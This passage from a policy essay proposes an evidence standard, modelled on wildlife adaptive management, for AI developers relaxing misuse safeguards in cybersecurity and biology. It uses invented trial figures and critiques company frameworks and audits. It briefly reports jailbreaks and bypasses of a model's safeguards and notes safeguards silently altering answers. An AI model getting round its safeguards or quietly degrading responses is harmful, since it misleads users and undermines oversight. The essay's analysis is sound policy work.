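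A trigger can also fail because nobody has to obey it. Schultz and Nie examined six cases on US public lands and in wildlife management and found that limited enforceability was a recurring problem. According to them, the Forest Service adopted the language of adaptive management in its 2005 and 2008 planning rules, but made forest plans "aspirational" and dropped a firm standard for keeping wildlife populations viable. Such flexibility lets an agency change course or do nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI's policies have the same weakness, since they reserve the right to narrow or suspend access at the companies' sole discretion.

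Courts offer some check on public agencies. The Environmental Law Institute's *Irreconcilable Differences or Comfortably Compatible* reports that lawsuits attacking adaptive plans as too vague fail more often than they succeed, although inadequate monitoring and vague triggers have caused problems for agencies. Outsiders have even less to enforce when an AI developer makes a voluntary promise.

A developer may learn nothing from a trigger, even one that works. Ruhl and Fischman (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, call a diluted version of adaptive management that amounts to contingency planning "a/m-lite", and Schultz and Nie thought most of their cases fitted that description. A developer that tightens its filters whenever it bans more accounts has a contingency plan, but to learn anything it would also have to predict how many more bans better detection alone would produce.

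### Why most programmes failed

Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, reviewed more than 100 attempts to use adaptive management. Most had failed in that nobody ran the experiment. Walters blamed a shortage of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit to uncertainty, and a lack of people willing to do the hard work of leading a complicated new programme.

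Westgate and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reviewed 1,336 articles on adaptive management in relevant fields. Only 61 claimed to describe a project that was actually doing it. These covered 54 projects, of which 27 published quantitative results and 13 compared their results with an underlying model. According to the review's table, only four of those 13 clearly met all six criteria, and the duck programme was one of them. Some successful projects may never have been published in a journal, but Westgate and colleagues cite other evidence that such projects are rare.

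A legal duty doesn't solve the problem by itself. In a comment on *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters cites California's marine reserves. State law required an adaptive approach, and many people took part in choosing the sites, but few showed interest in the monitoring needed to find out which reserves worked.

AI developers have an advantage on the first of Walters's three causes, because their systems already record much of what users do. Admitting uncertainty is likely to be harder, because a company that has told customers and governments that a relaxation is safe will be reluctant to publish a 40% probability that it helps attackers more than defenders.

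The duck programme also had a deadline. Until 2026, each year's hunting regulations expired at the end of the season, so hunting could not resume without a new decision. Each decision required at least four official publications, and from 2018 to 2025 the last appeared an average of seven days before the season opened. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) replaces this process with a memorandum every three years, or sooner if the decision rules require a change. The Service will still review the data and decide on harvest levels every year.

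The useful part of this reform for AI is that it separates agreeing on a rule, which can be slow and public, from applying it, which has to be fast. But the yearly review could become a formality once nothing expires if it is skipped. Because AI access changes quickly, a developer should keep the expiry date as well as the review.

### Testing one AI relaxation

Suppose a developer is considering whether to let vetted security teams use a model to write exploits, so that they can confirm which flaws in their own systems are dangerous. Under one hypothesis, defenders gain more than attackers because confirming flaws is the step that slows their repairs. Under the other, attackers gain more because defenders are mostly short of staff to install patches and so benefit little, while stolen and misused accounts become much more valuable.

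The developer could use the randomised trial described earlier, with 60 organisations in each group for six months. If each organisation with relaxed access has about 17 approved users, the trial covers roughly 500 account-years of relaxed access. Serious misuse would be too rare to count, so the developer would count access violations instead (stolen accounts and attacks on systems outside a user's authorised scope). The numbers below are invented, and the developer would have to write down the predictions before the trial began.

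| | Prediction if defenders gain more | Prediction if attackers gain more | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra serious flaws fixed per organisation | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Access violations detected | 1 | 5 | 2 |

With the spread assumed earlier for such a trial, the difference in flaws fixed has a standard error of about 3.7, so a difference of 7 is about 1.8 times as likely under the first model as under the second. Two violations are about 2.2 times as likely under the first model (18% against 8%). Together, the two results are about 4 times as likely under the first model, so if each model started with a 50% probability, the first now has a probability of about 80%.

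Whether 80% is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose expanding to the next 500 organisations would bring a net benefit of $10 million a year if the first model is right and a net loss of $30 million if the second is. Expansion is then worthwhile only if the first model has a weight above 75%. At 80%, the developer would expand access and make new predictions for the larger group. If the weight were between a lower threshold, such as 40%, and 75%, it would keep access as it is and collect more data. Below the lower threshold, it would return the first group to the standard safeguards.

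Two models are too few, however. If the trial had found ten extra fixes and five violations, the calculation would put 84% of the weight on the model in which attackers gain more, although that model had predicted only two extra fixes. The mallard programme avoided this problem by using four models, one for each combination of positions on its two points of disagreement. If the developer did the same, pairing high or low benefit with high or low misuse, 90% of the weight would go to the model in which both are high. The right response would then be to keep the access and improve account security, which the developer would have missed with only two models.

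The developer also needs a trigger for acting before the six months are up if something is going badly wrong. If violations reach a set number, for example, the head of the access programme might have to stop admitting new accounts and review the existing ones within two days. A threshold of five violations would have a 0.4% chance of causing a false alarm over the trial, but it would miss a real problem 44% of the time. Lowering the threshold to three would reduce missed problems to 12% and raise the chance of a false alarm to 8%, which seems better for a response as mild as pausing admissions. Cutting off every defender would justify a higher threshold or, preferably, a second trigger with its own measure. These percentages assume that violations are counted once, at the end of the trial, so a developer that checks continuously should use the boundaries of sequential testing.

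### Where learning by trial breaks down

Slow feedback is the most familiar difficulty. Lee (1999) warns in *Appraising Adaptive Management* that learning in the field may not lead to prediction or control in time to be useful. Ducks can be counted when they return every spring, but a victim may not discover a break-in until long after a trial of expanded access has ended. The developer should redo the calculation when violations are discovered late, even if it has already expanded access based on the earlier count.

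When the pandemic prevented the main duck survey in 2020 and 2021, the Service kept its old weights and used predicted populations instead of counts. That was reasonable because the population had decades of records. An AI developer that loses its monitoring, because customers are exempt from data retention or a detection system fails, has no such history to rely on, so the safer default is to admit nobody new until monitoring resumes.

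New models also make old evidence less relevant. A developer could handle this by moving the weights partway back to their starting point at each major release. If it moved them halfway, 80% would become 65%, below the 75% needed for expansion in the example. Existing users would keep their access, but the next group would wait for results with the new model. Some developers that release several models a year will find this too slow. They could shorten the wait by rerunning safeguard tests on each model, since a model that behaves much like its predecessor needs a smaller correction.

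Attackers also adapt to the rules. A patient criminal might behave well as one of 1,000 trial users and wait until there are 50,000, when a single account attracts less attention. A low violation rate in the first stage is therefore weaker evidence about later stages than the arithmetic implies. If the thresholds are public, someone who wanted to cut defenders off could also deliberately cause enough violations to set off the trigger. This is another reason to keep the first response mild and limited to the accounts involved while the developer investigates.

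Adaptive management barely works for the largest harms. Suppose one model of biology access predicts an engineered epidemic every 40 million account-years and another predicts one every 4 billion. After 10,000 account-years without an epidemic, the weight on the lower-risk prediction rises from 50% to 50.01%. The first observation that could clearly separate the two would be the epidemic itself. Learning by doing depends on mistakes small enough to correct, such as a season of overhunting, which managers can correct the next year.

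A developer can still use triggers in biology if it ties them to events well before any harm. One confirmed attempt to get help with a dangerous pathogen through an approved institution's account could be enough for the developer to suspend the institution's access and review how it passed vetting.

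## An evidence standard for relaxing a restriction

OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules for changing their safeguards. Most of these rules limit the added harm, ΔH, and few require evidence of the added defensive benefit, ΔB.

### The developers' own rules

In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this policy, and two companies could each cite the other to justify relaxing their own requirements. But the first two conditions would improve almost any relaxation, because they make the developer show what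 has changed and announce its response.

OpenAI justified the 2026 relaxations by the benefit to defenders, not by a rival's release, so the clause doesn't cover them. They fall under a more general rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which says the company does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework sets no level of assurance and so isn't much of a commitment. The criticism is fair, since a classifier that misses 3% of harmful requests and one that misses 0.1% could both count as sufficient.

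Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It requires Anthropic to make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes in its safeguards from significantly raising risk, and to report noteworthy changes, generally in its next Risk Report. Because these reports come out every three to six months, outsiders may learn of a relaxation months after it began. Each report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. This requirement comes closer to weighing ΔB against ΔH than anything in OpenAI's clause, but the policy doesn't specify what evidence of benefit would be enough.

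"Meaningfully" and "significantly" also allow harm to increase gradually. Suppose each relaxation raises expected harm by 10%, which a company might reasonably call insignificant. Ten relaxations would multiply it by about 2.6. A developer can avoid this by comparing every change with the last set of safeguards that passed a full test, rather than with the previous month's safeguards.

None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specific to cyberattacks, although many of Anthropic's relaxations have been in cybersecurity. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems, and one concerns automated research. For the less advanced of the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic's planned protections already include classifier exemptions for trusted users. Giving vetted users access in biology therefore wouldn't necessarily count as a change to the safeguards.

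Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the Risk Report. This is a good rule because marginal uplift is the part of the case that a company can most easily misjudge in its own favour. Outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research.

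The Next Web summarised the policy's February rewrite as a promise only to match competitors' safety efforts. The July text goes somewhat further, because Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, and only its more ambitious recommendations depend on other developers. But Anthropic still gave up an important commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

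In 2024 Anthropic planned to vet partners on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their intended use was before adjusting safeguards for them. The present tiers test trustworthiness much more thoroughly than benefit. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a user's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. This provision allows a quick reversal for misconduct but doesn't require one, and it doesn't cover a trial that finds no defensive benefit.

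### Outside audits and the November pause

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term that here covers AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). It is voluntary and had no dates at first. The companies have since agreed to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

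Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments concerns the evidence a company needs before it relaxes a safeguard, but an auditor already reviewing the controls could reasonably ask for that evidence.

In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is to last until the company's filters against misuse improve. Anthropic separately delayed its next model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend that delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

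Both decisions set a condition for going ahead, but "improve" and "satisfied" are not thresholds. Anthropic could set one using the automated system for finding jailbreaks described in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company compared this system with bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, aiming to match or exceed what all the bounty hunters found together, and reported in October that it had met this goal. It could run the same system against the old and new filters, and announce beforehand how large a fall in successful jailbreaks would end the pause.

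### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

Capability tests and field counts both show that finding flaws has become cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated network for $168, and Anthropic's open-source scans had produced 37,966 suspected flaws by November. People cite the first result as a reason to tighten safeguards and the second as a reason to loosen them, although both reflect much the same skill. If a new model doubles both the added benefit (ΔB) and the added harm (ΔH) of relaxing a restriction, the gap between them doubles, but whichever was larger stays larger. So neither a capability score nor a count of flaws can show whether relaxing a restriction does more good than harm.

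The two kinds of evidence conflict over what holds defenders back. Capability tests suggest that a stronger model would help them more. Field data suggest that many defenders need people to write and install patches. Open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported, while Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its own browser during a single test of Mythos Preview. The simplest explanation is that ΔB depends heavily on who gets access, so a result from one group of defenders shouldn't justify opening access to a very different one.

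Evidence about safeguards is also mixed. Testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before launch, yet Amazon's researchers got past part of its safeguards within three days of release. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models between December and August, yet unapproved people reportedly reached Mythos Preview on its first day. These findings are compatible, because a safeguard can resist broad attacks but fail against a narrow one, and unapproved people can gain access to a model without using it for attacks. But a developer that published only the reassuring finding from each pair would mislead readers.

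In biology, AI helped novices a lot on computer tasks but only a little in a real laboratory. How much relaxing a restriction raises the risk of an epidemic depends on whether computer tasks or laboratory work hold an attacker back. That may change with the next model, and field data won't settle it in time.

### A standard for three levels of stakes

The table combines the evidence from the earlier sections. No developer or regulator has adopted it, and its numbers are judgements that someone with better data should revise.

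| | Recoverable | Severe | Catastrophic | Main evidence behind the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible misuse | Under $10 million; victims recover within weeks | $10 million to $1 billion, or any deaths | Over $1 billion, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Break-even rates; California's definition of catastrophic risk |
| Evidence beforehand | Same harmful requests run on old and new safeguards; same tasks run on the best free model | Also adaptive attacks on the complete system, staged account theft, and a randomised trial ready to start | Also a threat model that outside experts have reviewed, and a specific test of the benefit | A fall in blocks can hide a rise in misses; capability tests rarely compare levels of access |
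| Who checks it | Developer; outsiders relabel a random sample | Auditor with access to raw records, who reports publicly before each expansion | Independent body that can refuse | Elevidys; Anthropic's scoring of the Amazon bypass |
| Rollout | Random 5% of users for a month, then everyone | 60 vetted organisations, with 60 more waiting; then 500 | Named institutions, each for one task; finished output only where possible | Makena's lost comparison group; the rule of three |
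| Monitoring | Monthly blocks, estimated misses and active accounts | Also flaws fixed, access violations, and staged misuse every quarter | Also human review of every flag; no exemptions from data retention | Vaccine surveillance; threat reports without denominators |
| Expiry | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months or the next model, whichever is sooner | Makena's four extra years; European drug authorisations |
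| Reversal triggers | Misses above a preset limit; no measurable benefit by expiry | Three access violations in the first stage; one serious misuse; no extra fixes in the trial | One confirmed attempt at misuse; one stolen account; loss of monitoring | Fable 5's suspension without a threshold; unenforced forest plans |
| Steps of reversal | Send the affected requests to a weaker model, then restore the old safeguard | Stop admissions within two days; restrict the accounts involved; end the stage, keeping a pre-agreed list of critical defenders | Suspend the institution at once, then any others with the same weakness; reopen only after a published test | Fable 5's total shutdown; defenders' loss of Mythos 5 |

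The level of evidence required depends on the worst plausible misuse, because one rare catastrophe can do as much harm as all the ordinary cases combined. Developers will be tempted to choose a low level, so whoever checks the evidence at the next level up should confirm their choice.

The boundaries also determine what a developer can show with field data. At the earlier figure of $50,000 of benefit per account-year, the break-even rate is one serious misuse per 200 account-years if each incident costs $10 million, and one per 20,000 if each costs $1 billion. To show that misuse is below the second rate, a developer would need 60,000 account-years with no serious misuse, even if it detected every case, so a clean record is weak evidence in the catastrophic column.

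In the severe column, 60 organisations with about 17 users each would produce roughly 500 account-years in the six-month first stage. If no misuse were detected, that would show only that the misuse rate is below 0.6%, six times the break-even rate for misuses that cost $50 million. The first stage is meant to measure the benefit and expose weak account controls. The second stage would add about 8,500 account-years over a year, assuming the auditor renews it at six months. If no misuse were detected in that year, that would show the rate is below 0.1%, even if monitoring detected only half of all misuse.

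One serious misuse in the first stage wouldn't prove that the relaxation had failed, because there would be about a 40% chance of at least one case even if the true rate were exactly at break-even. One case is therefore a reason to stop admitting users and investigate. A trial that finds no extra fixes is a better reason to end access, because defenders would lose little and no benefit would offset the risk.

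For catastrophic harms, the developer has to build its case from parts it can test: what the relaxed model adds to free tools, how long the remaining safeguards would delay an attacker, and whether an approved institution would notice an employee's misuse. The benefit should be equally specific, as in the test with disguised DNA orders. A hope such as "This will accelerate biodefence" shouldn't be enough to open this kind of access.

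### Applying the standard to Fable 5.1

Since September, every user has been able to use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, but not to write exploits. The right severity level for this permission is debatable. Searching one's own website is harmless, but users can also search open-source programs that run on millions of machines, where a flaw as serious as Log4Shell could do severe damage. The permission belongs in the severe column until a comparison with free models shows that attackers gain little from it.

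Anthropic's public record is strongest on the remaining safeguards, which the company and three outside testers examined. Readers can also estimate the added capability from the 17-point gap between the underlying model and Opus 4.8 on open-source programs. The record's only evidence of benefit is the 60% fall in interruptions, which doesn't show that anyone fixed more flaws.

Several things are missing from that record:

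- a comparison with the best free model on the same projects
- a count of the additional flaws that users fixed
- an outside check of the whole case, and not only of the exploit safeguards
- an expiry date and a reversal trigger

Anthropic also gave the permission to everyone at once, so it has no comparison group. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs. If Anthropic decides to allow these, it could create a comparison group by starting with a random subset of vetted users.

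One objection is that restrictions can't reliably separate finding flaws from exploiting them. The blogger thezvi argued in *AI #173*, during the June suspension, that nobody could fix the reported bypass, because a model that is good at writing secure code is necessarily good at finding insecure code. This is persuasive about finding flaws, which is part of repairing them, and Anthropic's September change in effect conceded it. The argument is less persuasive about writing exploits, since Anthropic's safeguards flagged nearly all attempts to do so in its tests, although often after many turns. Still, blocking only exploits does little against an attacker who can write the exploit alone or with another model.

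The appropriate trigger is a confirmed case in which an attacker used Fable 5.1 to find a flaw in someone else's software and then exploited it. A jailbreak would not work as the trigger, because users no longer need one to search for flaws. Anthropic would have trouble recognising an attack like this if the break-in was discovered after it had deleted the conversations. If it did find one, it could start with a narrow response, sending searches of popular open-source projects to Opus 4.8 but leaving alone users who have shown that they control the code. Without evidence that the permission led to extra fixes, it would lapse in March 2027, six months after it began.

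### Speed

Defenders have only a short lead, and a careful standard could use it up. In Landolt and colleagues' model, with two flaws in play, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks, two weeks shorter than a six-month trial. While organisations wait for access, the flaws they could have fixed stay open. Open-weight models trailed the leading ones by only 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks in 2025, so these organisations might get access just as attackers get a comparable model for free.

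Applicants would do much of the waiting anyway. Anthropic says that Red Team Access applications are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand, and it gives those who qualify a lower tier in the meantime. Choosing from that queue by lottery would not lengthen the average wait. The tests in the recoverable column take days, and half of the organisations in the severe column get access on the first day.

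The objection has more force against the second stage. Suppose the 500 organisations have 8,500 users. Holding them back for six months forgoes 4,250 account-years of use, worth about $210 million at the invented rate. If vetted users would commit three serious misuses per 1,000 account-years, at $50 million each, admitting them would do about $640 million of damage, for a net loss of about $425 million. If they would commit none, waiting would prevent no damage and lose the $210 million. On these figures, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of the higher misuse rate is above one in three. A developer with strong safeguard tests might well put that chance lower.

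So the standard needs a way to move faster. The auditor could review the trial after three months and allow early expansion if the results pass a stricter threshold set in advance. During a wave of attacks, the developer could also admit named defenders for 30 days without waiting for the trial, much as the FDA can waive its rule on confirmatory studies when those studies depend on an outbreak. The auditor would have to confirm afterwards that the emergency was real, so that the developer couldn't use the exception routinely.

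These exceptions make less sense when the stakes are catastrophic. A few months' delay to a vaccine project could lead to many deaths if an epidemic began in that time, but a method for making a virus more transmissible could stay dangerous for decades.

### Open-weight models

If attackers can download a capable model and remove its safeguards, a restriction on Fable or GPT-6 mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules. The evidence for this became stronger during 2026. The open-weight GLM-5.1 could exploit almost none of the flaws in ExploitGym, but the later GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits.

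This is a good argument for lifting old restrictions, and the standard should make them easy to lift. When a free model does the same tasks about as well, the block no longer protects anyone and the developer can drop it without a trial. Expiry dates on restrictions would also be sensible, because somebody would then have to repeat the comparison. But the argument applies to one capability at a time. GLM-5.3's ability to write an exploit for a known flaw doesn't show that it can take over a hardened network, and keeping that second skill from attackers for a few months may give defenders enough time to patch.

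Free models also reduce the benefit of relaxing, except for defenders whose employer or regulator forbids them to use one.

Letting each developer make this comparison alone is risky. OpenAI promised to stay more protective if a rival's release led it to adjust. But if every company only has to be slightly stricter than the least careful one, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Anthropic's requirement for additional approval helps, as does its promise to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution is small. An outsider should run the comparison for the upper two levels.

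### Large firms and gatekeepers

Vetting suits organisations that already have certificates, background checks and a compliance department. A town's water company may have one person in charge of computers, and the volunteers who maintain a widely used program may have no organisation behind them. A system that demands more evidence will probably favour big applicants even more. It also leaves a few AI companies, with some help from the US government, to decide who around the world may use the best tools to defend themselves.

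Critics suspect that these companies also have other motives. When Fable 5 came out in June, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argued that the strict measures showed that Anthropic intended to protect or entrench its lead. Some of these measures changed the model's behaviour without notice to the user. Anthropic apologised within days for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. A defender who doesn't know that a safeguard has weakened an answer may wrongly conclude that a system is secure. Any standard should therefore require developers to disclose when a safeguard has changed or replaced a response.

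The developer can reduce the bias towards large firms by reserving places in the trial for small ones and reporting their results separately. Small firms may benefit more per account because they have less expertise of their own, or they may benefit less because they have nobody to install patches. The developer should also publish approval rates by firm size and country. Rejected applicants to Anthropic's programme can reapply after seven days, but an appeal to somebody outside the company would be a better check on unfair refusals.

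Small organisations don't always need their own accounts. Anthropic accepts applications from firms that want to use its models for clients, who receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. It also accepts some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. A water company could get most of the protection this way without vetting, and with much less opportunity for misuse, but it would still depend on a vendor that Anthropic had approved. Under the standard, gatekeepers must explain their decisions, but they are still needed because nobody has yet found a way to restrict a dangerous capability without them.

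The cost of gathering this evidence may also favour large AI developers. A small developer probably can't recruit 120 organisations. Several small developers could share a trial through an industry body, provided they were testing similar changes.

### Developers as judges of their own case

Anthropic and OpenAI design the tests, choose which results to publish and earn money from the accounts they approve. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that in Anthropic's long safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On this view, requiring more evidence would only give the companies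 more material to select from.

Anthropic already has some good rules for choosing reviewers of its Risk Reports, and the companies that signed the accord could adopt them for their auditors. A reviewer should not depend entirely on AI companies for its income, and the people doing the review must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. The Trust approves the choice. Reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. The companies could also pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors, so that no company can reward a friendly one.

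Outside evaluators embedded in a company could also see what it leaves out. For example, they could check whether it had tried five relaxations and published only the one that looked best. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, and proposes that the law require them.

Governments are not neutral judges either. The US government suspended Fable 5 without publishing its evidence. Newsday (2026) reported that President Trump signed an order in June for voluntary federal vetting of advanced models for up to a month before release. By September, a coalition of advocates was still asking the White House to publish the framework behind it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). An independent body that can refuse access when the stakes are catastrophic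 should have to publish its reasons, with only the dangerous details removed.

The developer should publish its predictions, main measure and thresholds before the trial starts, regardless of who does the checking. Elevidys won full approval after its trial missed its main outcome, but everyone could see the miss because the company had named that outcome beforehand.
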